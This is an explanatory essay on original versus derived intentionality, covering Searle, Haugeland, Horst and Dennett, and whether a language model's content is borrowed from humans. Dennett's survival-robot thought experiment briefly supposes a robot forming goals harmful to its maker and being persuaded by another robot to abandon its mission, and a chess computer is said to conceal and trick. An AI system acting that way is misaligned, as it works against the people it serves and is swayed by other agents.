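# Original and derived intentionality, and whether the content of AI systems is borrowed from humans

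## What are original, derived and as-if intentionality?

Intentionality is the property of being about something, representing it or being directed at it. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland observe in *Intentionality* (1987) that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Many philosophers think that people's thoughts are about things in their own right, while books, maps and computers are about things only because people use them to record and pass on what they think. On this view, thoughts have original intentionality and books have derived intentionality. Haugeland and another American philosopher, John Searle, gave the distinction its current form around 1980, when both were asking whether a computer could have a mind. Chatbots have since made the distinction harder to apply, because engineers build them from text that other people wrote, but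 they produce sentences that nobody wrote.

### Aboutness, content and error

The content of a state, a sentence or a picture is what it represents. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary. The belief is about South Bend, and its content is that the weather there is dreary, which may be true or false. Two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ in content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the ancient Greeks took the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus for two different bodies. Both are the planet Venus, but a Greek could rationally believe that Hesperus rises in the evening and deny that Phosphorus does.

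Anything with content of this sort can be wrong. People who believe that tomatoes are vegetables are mistaken about tomatoes, which they could not be unless they were thinking of tomatoes. Someone can learn from a puddle that it rained, but the puddle itself cannot be mistaken. If a burst pipe made it, the person who inferred rain made the error.

Thoughts can also be about things that do not exist. Nobody can sit next to a person who is not there, but people have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. Dennett and Haugeland deny that the believer's thought is about the idea of Poseidon, which does exist. An atheist can agree that the idea exists without believing in the god, and someone who wants the diamond does not want the idea of it, which she already has. Speaks suggests that a name like "Zeus" has a content that does not pick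 anything out.

"Intentionality" is a misleading word because it means aboutness, not intending to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the word comes from a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or thing. An intention to catch a train has intentionality because it is about a future action, but a memory of the train or a fear of missing it has intentionality too. The distinction between intentionality and intention matters later because, on one influential theory, people's intentions give words their aboutness.

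The German philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term "intentionality" in 1874 and held that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have it. The "only" seems false, since words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not mental. Speaks thinks the best reply is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something without borrowing that aboutness from something else that already has it. Brentano's defenders can then make the narrower claim that only minds have original intentionality.

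### Three sentences about thirst

In 1992 Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, set out the categories with three sentences, which run roughly as follows:

- I am thirsty, because I have had nothing to drink all day.
- My lawn is thirsty, because nobody has watered it for a week.
- In French, "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

He sorts them by what must be the case for each to be true. The sentence about the speaker is true only if the speaker really feels thirsty, and that feeling is about something because it includes a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and he thinks that humans and some other animals have it as part of their biology. The lawn doesn't have to feel anything. The grass is dry, and the speaker talks as if it were thirsty because the speaker would be thirsty in its place. As-if intentionality is therefore a manner of speaking and not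 a kind of intentionality. The remark about French is literal, like the first sentence, since the French sentence does have that meaning. But the French sentence's intentionality is derived, because its meaning comes from how French speakers use it, and the same sounds might have meant something else or nothing.

Intentionality is as-if when the ascription isn't literally true, as with the lawn. It is derived when the ascription is literally true but depends on how people use or regard the thing, as with the French sentence. It is original when the ascription is literally true and would stay true however people used or regarded the thing.

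As-if talk is harmless unless someone takes it literally. Searle's favourite example is a passage from a pharmacology journal that describes the gut as a highly intelligent organ with a well-developed capacity for making decisions. He argues that if we took this literally, we would also have to take literally the remark that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth, and everything in the universe would have a mind. This is a good argument against anyone who counts all regular behaviour as intentionality, but a weaker one against someone with a stricter standard. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, finds it unfair to Dennett, who denies that there is any original intentionality but also denies that a lectern has beliefs, since physics alone explains why it stays where it is. Searle himself grants that fleas and grasshoppers are hard to classify.

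A thought and a note on the kitchen table can both have the content that the cat is hungry. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue, in a passage reproduced in *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011), that the difference lies in what gives each of them that content. The note's content is derived, but that doesn't make it a lesser sort of content.

The usual account of how language derives its meaning from thought starts by distinguishing sentence meaning, which is what the words mean in the language, from speaker meaning, which is what a person means by uttering them. When a dinner guest says that it is getting late, the sentence is about the hour, but the guest means that she wants to go home. She has a communicative intention, which is to get her host to understand that she wants to leave, and to understand it by recognising that intention. The British philosopher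 Paul Grice and his followers built a two-step theory on such intentions, which Speaks lays out. What a speaker means depends on her communicative intentions, and what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in silent thought, where there is no audience, and that speakers often don't have such elaborate intentions in ordinary talk. Most philosophers in the field, though by no means all, still expect some explanation of language in terms of thought to succeed.

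### Intrinsic and original

Searle writes of "intrinsic" intentionality and Haugeland of "original" intentionality. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, but their meanings differ. Intentionality is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on observers or users, that is, on how anybody treats or describes the thing that has it. It is original if it isn't borrowed from something else that has content. (Searle contrasts the intrinsic with both the derived and the as-if, so for him being intrinsic and being original go together.) Both kinds can still depend on relations to other things. A thought about water may owe its content partly to the substance in the thinker's rivers, but it doesn't borrow that content from the rivers, because they have none.

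Intentionality can be intrinsic, in the sense that it doesn't depend on an observer, and still be partly borrowed. A case from Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, shows this, though he uses it for another purpose. A child who is learning to speak says that the barrister wasn't nice to daddy. She hardly knows what a barrister is, but she seems to believe something about one, and the usage of the adults around her determines what the word covers. Philosophers use the term deference for using a word with whatever reference it has for the people from whom one learned it. On Bourget's definition, a representation is derived if its having content must consist at least partly in other states that have content, or in relations to them. The child's belief fits this definition, even though nobody has to be using or interpreting her for her to have it.

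Intentionality could also be original without being intrinsic, but the example depends on a theory of belief. Some philosophers hold that to believe something just is to behave in ways that an ideal observer would best make sense of by ascribing the belief. If so, a castaway's belief that there is a spring behind the hill depends on an observer, if only a possible one, and is not intrinsic. It is still original, because she got it from nobody else. Anyone who rejects the theory, as Searle does, will reject the example too.

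### A thermostat, a map and a calculator

Searle treats the remark that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature as an as-if ascription, like the remark that his lawn is thirsty. The number on the thermostat's display has derived intentionality. It is about the temperature of the room because a manufacturer calibrated the scale for people to read. Both kinds of ascription can apply to one device because the categories classify what people say about the device, and classify the device itself only indirectly.

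A road map is the clearest case of derived intentionality. Its meaning depends on people, because its likeness to the streets isn't enough to determine what it represents. A picture of a man walking up a hill looks equally like a man walking backwards down it, an old point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Mapmakers and readers have to settle that a blue line on the map stands for a river, and which river it stands for.

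How much people contribute is less obvious with a pocket calculator. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) imagines a machine that shuffles digits and arithmetical signs by fixed rules, and he tries out translations of its output. One arbitrary scheme turns the string 7401 into "1 × 4 =", and the finished strings are mostly false sums. Under another scheme, "7" stands for nine, "4" for minus, "0" for six and "1" for equals, so the same string reads "9 − 6 =" and the finished strings are true. Someone who knows arithmetic can then predict the machine's next mark, which will be the one that stands for three. Haugeland says that nothing in the marks themselves favours either scheme. But he adds that a scheme that makes the strings true is rare and connects the marks with numbers in a way that is not arbitrary, so people cannot read a calculator any way they like and still make sense of it.

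That constraint alone does not make the meaning the calculator's own. Haugeland reports the common view that computers, like books, do not mean anything by their symbols. Searle went further and argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. On either account, saying that the calculator knows seven eights are fifty-six is as-if talk. The "56" on its display has derived content, because people fixed what the digits stand for.

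### Why a chatbot's sentence is harder to place

Suppose a chatbot answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The chatbot runs on a language model, a network with a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, engineers collect text, most of it written by people who meant something by it and gave no thought to training a machine. The network assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The network comes to give "Madrid" a high probability after "the capital of Spain is" because writers mostly continued that way. Human intentions enter through the writers' sentences and the engineers' choice of text and training goal, but no one assigns any value in the network to stand for Madrid.

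A network trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so the engineers train it further. Raters compare the model's answers under the company's guidelines, and the engineers adjust the network to favour the kinds of answers that score well, often using a second model in place of the raters. The intentions of the raters and of the people who wrote the guidelines enter the process at this stage. The engineers also set tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test. People choose the task and the check but don't supply the steps, so the network may arrive at a method that none of them had in mind. In the last stage, prompting, the company writes standing instructions, a user types a question for her own purpose, and the model produces a reply piece by piece.

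It is fairly uncontroversial that the sentence meaning of the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is derived from English speakers, just as the meaning of Searle's French sentence is derived from French speakers. But speaker meaning requires someone who meant the reply, and it is unclear who that could be. The writers of the training text wrote about Madrid but did not write this reply. The engineers wanted true answers but had no particular city in mind. The user was asking what the capital was, so she can hardly have been asserting it. That leaves the model, and if the model meant it, the model must have states of its own that are about Madrid.

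Dennett and Haugeland described something close to this case in 1987. They imagined an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, with its index turned into a system that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with a person, but the answers would be about things only as a by-product of people's use of a tool. Dennett and Haugeland called this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument". The parallel with language models is also imperfect, because some author wrote and meant every entry in the encyclopedia, whereas a language model can produce a sentence that no one has written before. Haugeland had already given a possible reason to credit some machines with opinions of their own. A book takes no notice of what is printed in it, which is one reason to credit the opinions to its author. But a robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and changed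 them in the face of contrary evidence would seem to have opinions of its own. Current chatbots do some of this, and philosophers disagree over whether describing them this way is literal or only as-if, like calling a lawn thirsty.

They also disagree over what would follow from the human origin of the training text, and the word "derived" is ambiguous here. Horst, in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, separates two complaints about computer symbols. One is that symbols get their meaning from minds that already had meaningful states. The other, more radical, is that calling a symbol meaningful is already a remark about minds, so that symbols and thoughts don't share a single property of meaning. The related distinction between causal and constitutive dependence fits the chatbot better. A pupil's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain depends causally on her teacher, who is part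 of the explanation of why she has it. The French sentence depends constitutively on French speakers, because its meaning consists partly in facts about them, and if they had used the words differently, its content would have been different. No one doubts that a language model depends causally on human writers. If that is the only way it depends on them, its content could be as much its own as the pupil's is. If it also depends on them constitutively, as the French sentence depends on French speakers, its content is borrowed, however well the model answers.

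## Why would a computer's meaning come only from its makers and users?

Searle gave the best-known argument that computers borrow all their meaning from people. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols, and he argues that following such rules is never enough to understand what the symbols mean. Any meaning the symbols have must therefore come from elsewhere, and he thinks it comes from the people who program and use the machine. His argument supports the claim that rules are not enough much better than the claim that the meaning comes from people. Haugeland started from nearly the same view of computers but thought it was still an open question whether all their meaning comes from people.

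### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) responds to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but a reader can work out that he did not, and so could Schank's program. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle used the name "strong AI" for their general view that a computer with the right program has a mind and is not just a tool for studying minds.

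He then imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room while people outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which symbols to hand back based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information about restaurants, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good. But he understands only the English stories. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so understanding cannot consist in running the program.

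Searle later set out the argument as numbered premises in a *Scientific American* article, excerpted in MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015). "Syntax" here refers to the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" refers to what the symbols mean.

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
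4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Premise 1 leaves open that a computer's symbols could have meanings, even if the computer manipulates them without using those meanings. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, points out that "formal" in the phrase "formal symbol manipulation" describes the manipulation, not the symbols. For example, the rules of a geometry proof are formal because someone can check that a step is legal without knowing what a line is, but the proof is still about lines.

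The argument depends mainly on premise 3. The room is meant to support it, and Searle adds a second consideration. Suppose he gets bored and decides to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in at the window reads them as stock market predictions. He sees no limit to the readings people could give the symbols, and nothing in the shuffling that makes one of them correct.

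Searle's conclusion about programs leaves open whether machines can think. He thinks some can, since brains are machines, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He accepts that his own computer could logically give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he considers the idea scientifically hopeless. Yet he also writes that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. That claim needs a further premise, that nothing else about a computer, including its physical workings and its connections with the world, gives its states content. The Chinese room can't support this premise, because Searle designed it to separate the program from everything else.

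### The systems reply and the robot reply

The systems reply came from researchers at Berkeley. They granted that the man does not understand Chinese but said that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

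That last step is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man who weighs eighty kilos has a heart that weighs less than one. Searle saw that an opponent might similarly say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But his opponents deny that this is all the Chinese subsystem knows. His stronger objection was to ask what reason anyone has to believe that the second subsystem understands, apart from the fact that the answers come out right, though whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too, since someone could describe digestion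 as information processing. Nobody, however, has found a description under which a stomach answers questions. Searle treats the man's ignorance as evidence about the system, while his opponents rely on the system's answers, and the thought experiment gives neither side a reason to switch.

The same disagreement arises over neural networks, which include language models. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that Searle had designed the room with traditional AI in mind, and that a large enough network might have mental features that its units lack. Searle responded by imagining a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who each do the work of some of a network's units and connections. Nobody in the hall understands Chinese. One man working step by step could also carry out any computation that the whole hall can, so Searle thinks replacing the rule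 book with a network makes no difference. If he is right about the room, he is probably right about the gym, but the systems reply can be made against both.

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable limbs. Searle first noted that this reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the handling of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he knows none of this and still understands nothing. But his opponents expected the robot to understand, not the operator, so this argument leads back to the previous one.

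The robot reply is a stronger objection to Searle's claim about makers and users. If a symbol's regular connection with hamburgers, through the camera, helped to make it a symbol for hamburgers, its content would come neither from the program alone nor from anyone's interpretation. Searle denies that such connections could be enough, but the man's ignorance of them does not prove Searle right, since they exist whether or not the man knows about them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later called the problem of connecting symbols with things "the symbol grounding problem."

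### Does a computer contain symbols at all?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer handles symbols. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, decided that this conceded too much, and he repeated the new argument in his 1992 book. On the standard definition, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computer reads and writes 0s and 1s. But someone who opens a computer will find no digits there. In one textbook design, engineers count four volts as one digit and seven volts as the other. They could build an equivalent machine out of water pipes, or even cats, mice and cheese, if they treated its states the same way. Searle concludes that nothing is a 0 or a 1 unless somebody treats it as one. Similarly, we might find rocks shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody sat on them.

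Searle summarizes his position by saying that the Chinese room argument showed that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and that his later argument shows that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. If he is right, a computer depends on people both for having symbols and for what those symbols mean.

Searle illustrates this with the wall behind him, which he says is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. An obvious reply is that a real computer does something different when someone presses a different key, and the wall does not. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation that required the right causal relations between states would probably exclude the wall. He doesn't think it would help, because it would still take an observer to call a causal pattern a computation. He was a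 little more cautious in an exchange in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that nobody had yet given a clear meaning to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, but that somebody might.

Even if Searle is right that syntax depends on observers, it doesn't follow that a machine's content does. By the same reasoning, a brain is not intrinsically a computer, yet Searle doesn't conclude that a brain's content depends on observers. He thinks brains have content because of their physical causal powers. Machines also have physical causal powers, which don't depend on how anyone describes them. He may believe that these are the wrong powers, but he needs a separate argument for that.

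### Haugeland's formal systems

Haugeland agreed that a computer's rules operate without regard to meaning, but he was more impressed by how much such rules can achieve. He defined a formal system as something like a game, specified by its tokens, its starting position and the moves its rules allow. Nothing outside the game is relevant to it, and a player can always tell for certain whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. An automatic formal system is a physical device that makes the moves by itself, like a chess set that plays without players. On this account, a computer is an automatic formal system with an interpretation, which is a systematic way of assigning meanings to its tokens so that its outputs consistently make sense.

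In arithmetic and logic, making sense mostly means being true. One rule of algebra lets us cancel a term that is added to both sides of an equation. We can apply the rule by looking only at the shapes on the page, yet it never leads from a true equation to a false one, whatever numbers the letters stand for. This illustrates Haugeland's slogan that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". If a machine starts from truths and uses only rules like this, everything it produces will be true.

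The slogan was his way around an old puzzle, which he took up again in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). What it is reasonable to conclude from some symbols depends on what they mean. If something inside the machine pays attention to their meaning, then it is a little thinker whose own thinking needs explaining. If nothing does, the machine doesn't seem to be reasoning. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), quotes Haugeland on the second half of the puzzle and replies that a reasoner that had to consult the meaning of every rule before applying it would never get started, so at some point "the logic must be built into the machinery". If this is right, applying basic rules without consulting their meaning does not distinguish a machine from a person.

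Outside mathematics, a true answer doesn't always make sense. If we ask a machine for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" and "I don't know" are both sensible answers. Even "Chicago", which is false, makes more sense than the true but irrelevant reply that two and seven are nine. If the machine has a camera, an interpretation of its tokens must also fit what is in front of the camera. If it regularly produces a certain token when a rabbit runs by, it is probably wrong to interpret that token as reporting a flaming giraffe. Haugeland admits that nobody has a satisfactory general account of making sense.

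His standard partly answers Searle's bored man and the woman at the window. As with the calculator, most schemes for reading a machine's tokens produce nonsense. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* adapts a puzzle of Haugeland's in which fourteen letters stand for the ten digits and the four signs of arithmetic. The letters can be matched to these symbols in more than 87 billion ways, and only one gives ordinary arithmetic. The woman at the window can call any symbol a stock-market prediction, but she will have to keep changing her scheme to make sense of each new output, so she can never use it to predict what the machine will do next.

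But the answer is only partial, because sometimes two schemes work equally well. Haugeland describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that has the same structure as peg solitaire, so every legal move in one corresponds to a legal move in the other. A machine's play makes equal sense whether we read its tokens as pegs or as dominoes. In a case like this, Searle can fairly say that we decide which game the machine is playing, unless the machine is connected to actual pegs.

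A good interpretation still leaves open whether the meaning belongs to the machine or to its interpreters. Haugeland treats the claim that it belongs to the interpreters as an example of the "hollow shell" strategy. People who use this strategy say that however well a machine acts, it doesn't really understand, because it lacks some further ingredient, such as consciousness, caring about anything, or original intentionality. Haugeland asks what it would take for something to have original intentionality, and how we know that computers can't have it. Leaving aside divine inspiration, he thinks it must depend on a thing's structure and on its dispositions in relation to its environment. He finds it hard to see how these could be unsuitable in a robot that always acted intelligently and responded to every challenge.

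Searle would say that a robot's materials could easily be unsuitable. For him intentionality is a product of biology, like photosynthesis, and a simulation of photosynthesis doesn't make sugar. The two philosophers disagree mainly about what content depends on. If it depends on what a thing is disposed to do, a robot with all the right dispositions has it, but if it depends on the causal powers of particular materials, the robot may have those dispositions and still lack content. Searle doesn't identify these powers and says science must find out which materials have them, so it isn't obvious how he can be confident that no existing computer does.

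Haugeland was sceptical of thinking machines. He expected more from what he called the "poor substitute" strategy, which is to argue that computers will never even act as though they had the full range of human common sense. He compared the two strategies to two remarks about making wine from coal tar. One is that it wouldn't be wine whatever it tasted like, and the other is that nobody will ever get it to taste like wine. Chatbots now hold ordinary conversations about almost anything, so the second kind of objection has become harder to defend for machines, and sceptics have to rely more on the first.

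### An encyclopedia and a chess computer

Dennett and Haugeland compare three cases. A printed encyclopedia contains information only because people designed it for their own use. The automated encyclopedia, which answers questions, seems to have the goal of answering correctly, but people gave it that goal. The last case is a chess computer with less "slavish" goals. It tries to beat its human opponent, to conceal what it "knows" and perhaps to trick him. Some of its states represent the position on the board, and some of its processes explore how the game might continue. Even so, most people will say that it is only a toy and that all these goals and representations are derived.

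Dennett and Haugeland say that this theme has convinced many thinkers that no artifact could have the sort of intentionality people have, although it isn't really an argument. It consists of three examples and a generalisation, and it needs a premise to connect them. One possible premise is that if each improvement to a machine leaves its intentionality derived, any number of improvements will. But this kind of reasoning is unreliable. It would also imply that children never learn English, because no single day's learning takes a child from not understanding English to understanding it.

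A better candidate is that when people make a thing for their own purposes, any content its states have consists in those purposes. This premise makes the argument valid: people make every computer for some purpose, so every computer's content is derived. But the examples don't justify moving from the claim that a thing's content depends causally on its makers' purposes to the claim that it consists in them. A couple might have a daughter so that somebody will take over the farm, and bring her up to want it. Her thoughts about the farm are still her own. Someone may object that she, unlike a computer, has a brain that would produce thoughts whatever her parents had planned. Perhaps so, but then the argument depends on Searle's claim about biology, and no longer on whether a thing was made for a purpose.

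The chess computer gives some reason to doubt the premise, because its programmers may not know what plan lies behind its moves. But the plan's content could still come from them. French speakers settle the meaning of sentences that none of them has ever uttered by settling what the words mean and how they combine. Similarly, programmers who decide which code stands for a bishop and which for each square settle the meaning of any position the machine represents. A language model is a harder case, because nobody made such decisions about its internal states.

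### Is derived meaning the same thing as mental content?

Everyone so far has assumed that a thought and a computer's symbol can have the same property, aboutness, and that the only question is where the symbol got it. Horst thinks this may be mistaken. He starts from Aristotle's observation about the word "healthy". We call Jones healthy, and we also call fish a healthy food, by which we mean that eating it is good for the health of people like Jones, not that the fish itself is in good health. Someone who thought that Jones got his health from the health in the fish would have misunderstood the word.

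Horst suggests that "meaningful" may work in the same way. When we say that a symbol in a computer's memory means Madrid, we may be saying that people use it or interpret it as standing for Madrid. That is a fact about people's mental states, and it doesn't give the symbol any of the intentionality those states have. If so, "borrowed" is a poor metaphor, since the symbol receives nothing from people, and adding more meaningful symbols to a computer would bring it no closer to having thoughts.

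The objection creates problems for both sides. Anyone who hopes to explain thoughts as symbols in the head can't just cite computers as proof that symbols have the right sort of meaning. They could define a new sort, perhaps in terms of causal connections or Haugeland's consistent sense, but then they would have to show that thoughts have it. Horst compares this to redefining "healthy" as "full of vitamins". By that definition, a meal with ten thousand times the recommended dose is extremely healthy, even though it may poison you. But the objection also gives little support to people who think that machines have only derived meaning. If a symbol's conventional meaning is a different property from mental content, we can't tell whether a machine has mental content from the fact that people supply its symbols' conventional meaning. Similarly, an actor's lines get their meaning from the playwright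 and the English language, but she may have thoughts of her own while she speaks them.

The comparison with health may not be exact, because a person can believe the same thing that a sentence states. A note that reads "The cat is hungry" and the thought that the cat is hungry are true in the same circumstances. Jones and his dinner have nothing like this in common. The note and the thought seem to share the property of representing the cat as hungry, even if the note can have it only because of people. Horst could reply that the note is true only in the sense that it expresses a true thought. He says that the objection can't be settled without a full account of what symbols are.

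## Is human intentionality itself derived from natural selection?

Searle holds that people's thoughts, unlike the states of computers, are about things in their own right. Dennett agrees that books and ordinary machines have only derived intentionality, but he argues that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines. He made this case in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) and "The Myth of Original Intentionality" (1990), and returned to the main examples in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The examples give a strong reason to judge people and machines by the same standard. They are much weaker evidence that people borrow the content of their thoughts, because natural selection doesn't seem to have any content for people to borrow.

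### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett starts with a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. When a customer puts in a quarter, the machine goes into a state he calls Q, which we might loosely describe as "recognising" a quarter. It makes mistakes, since some metal slugs put it into Q and some good quarters do not. But physics doesn't determine which cases are mistakes. The same laws that make a quarter produce Q make certain slugs produce it, so we could just as well call the machine a detector of quarters-or-slugs. It counts as a quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

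Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. For many years, Panama's quarter-balboa had the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter, because American mints struck both from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the balboa is now the right coin and the US quarter is a slug. So what Q is about, if anything, must depend on something outside the machine.

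According to Dennett and Haugeland's article, when a machine built to detect quarters becomes a detector of balboas depends on how it came to be in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection, even if nobody has reset the counter that recorded ten years of quarters. If the machine went to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though people may soon notice that it is useful and start to rely on it.

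Searle can accept all of this, since it is an ordinary case of derived intentionality. The dispute begins when Dennett treats animals in the same way. When a frog's visual system detects a small, dark, moving spot, which in the wild is nearly always a fly, it sends a signal that triggers the frog's tongue. The signal could mean "fly" or "fly or pellet", since the frog would snap at either. Dennett's answer depends on why natural selection favoured the signal, which was that it helped frogs catch flies. He then imagines a zoo with no flies, where the keepers launch food pellets past the frogs. The frogs that are best at detecting pellets leave the most offspring, and after enough generations the signal is for detecting pellets. He thinks it would be a mistake to ask exactly when this became true.

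Dennett's human case comes from Hilary Putnam's "Twin Earth" thought experiment. While you are asleep, someone takes you to a planet with no horses but with "schmorses", a different species that looks just like them. You wake up, see one gallop past and think "a horse". Putnam would say that you are wrong, because your concept applies only to the species on Earth. Dennett replies that there may be no fact about whether your concept covered just that species or anything that looked like a horse. He tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about Siamese people who had only ever seen Siamese cats and called them "kats". When they first met a different sort of cat, nothing in their earlier use of the word settled whether it was a kat. He concludes that human meanings are just as derived as those of frogs and vending machines.

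The examples may show that content depends on a thing's surroundings and history, and that it is sometimes indefinite, but neither makes it borrowed. Thoughts about water can depend on rivers without borrowing their content from rivers. And if two friends can't decide whether a hot dog is a sandwich, their indecision doesn't make their concept of a sandwich borrowed.

Part of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "intrinsic". Dennett shows that nothing intrinsic to the machine, meaning nothing inside it, determines what Q is about. Searle uses "intrinsic" to mean that intentionality doesn't depend on observers or users. The frog's evolutionary history is outside the frog but doesn't depend on an observer.

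### The shopping list and the survival robot

If you write a shopping list, the marks on the paper have derived intentionality. Dennett, speaking for himself in part of his article with Haugeland, adds that if you memorise the list instead, whatever stores it in your brain has exactly the same status as the marks. His reason, given in 1987 and quoted in Nanay's *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), is that the meaning of the items depends on their role "in the larger scheme of purposes".

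The two lists do the same job in getting the shopping done, but this helps Dennett less than he thinks. The larger purposes belong to the shopper, who perhaps wants to make an omelette. So the example shows, at most, that a part of her brain gets its content from what she as a whole person is trying to do, not that her own purposes come from anything else. To show that, Dennett has to find something that is related to the shopper as she is related to her list, and he proposes natural selection.

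He introduces the idea with a thought experiment about a robot. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way to do it is to spend the centuries until then frozen in a capsule. The capsule will need power and protection, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. You could install it in one well-chosen place, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy, avoid danger and plan for situations you can't foresee. The robot will also have to deal with other people's robots and decide which of them to cooperate with. It will develop new goals from the one you gave it, and some of them may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

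Dennett is attacking the view that any intentionality in this robot can only be derived, because you built it for your own purposes. He calls this view "client centrism" and thinks its defenders must apply it to themselves. Natural selection produced organisms, which the biologist Richard Dawkins describes as survival machines for their genes. If the robot borrows all its intentionality from you, then you borrow all of yours from your genes, which would make them, in Dennett's phrase, the "Unmeant Meaners".

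The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The vending machine's states are about quarters or balboas only because of what people use or choose the machine for.
2. So those states have only derived intentionality.
3. The survival robot is also a machine that someone made for a purpose, so if that is enough to make intentionality derived, the robot has only derived intentionality.
4. Natural selection produced human bodies as survival machines for genes.
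5. Being a product of natural selection is no different, in any way that matters here, from being a product of engineering.
6. So if the robot has only derived intentionality, people have only derived intentionality.

The conclusion is conditional, so there are two ways to respond. One is to accept that people have only derived intentionality, as Dennett put it in 1987 and 1990. The other, which he recommends in the 1995 book, is to say that a sufficiently capable robot would have intentionality as real as ours. He sees little conflict between the two, because he thinks derived intentionality is real and there is no better kind for people to have.

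Many philosophers ignored the comparison with genes. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, says this dumbfounded him, since nobody in biology disputes that bodies come from a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. He is right that the biology is fairly ordinary, but the argument depends on how literally we take "interests", which he puts in quotation marks. Biologists can accept that some genes spread because of their effects on bodies without believing that genes want or represent anything.

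### Does natural selection have any content to lend?

Searle would reject step 5. Engineers have thoughts about what their machines are for, but natural selection has no thoughts, so it has no intentionality to pass on. He regards the claim that nature designed the eye for seeing as an as-if way of talking. In a passage from 1992 that Dennett quotes, Searle goes further and denies that the heart has any function beyond its causal relations. On his view, when we say that its function is to pump blood, we are picking out an effect we happen to value.

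Dennett replies that this has absurd consequences. If one biologist says eagles' wings are adaptations for flying, and another says they are racks for displaying feathers, Searle has to say that neither is closer to the truth. Dennett also argues that even an artifact's function need not come from its maker's thoughts. The vending machine's new owners might fall into the habit of relying on it without anyone forming an intention about what it should detect.

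Dennett also argues from a fable about two sealed boxes joined by a wire. Pressing the first button on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and pressing the second makes a green light flash. Scientists find that A sends B a string of ten thousand bits each time, and almost never the same string twice. They can trace every step inside both boxes, but they can't work out what the "red" strings have in common. The programmers then explain that each box contains a large database of facts, and that the two databases use different internal languages. The first button makes A send a sentence that is true according to its database, and the second makes it send a false one. B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true and green for false. Nobody could have explained the pattern without asking what the strings meant.

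Dennett makes the same point about evolution. Someone could record every physical event in the life of every giraffe and still be unable to explain why giraffes have long necks, unless they asked what long necks were good for. He thinks this justifies taking what he calls the intentional stance towards natural selection, or "Mother Nature", which means explaining or predicting what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

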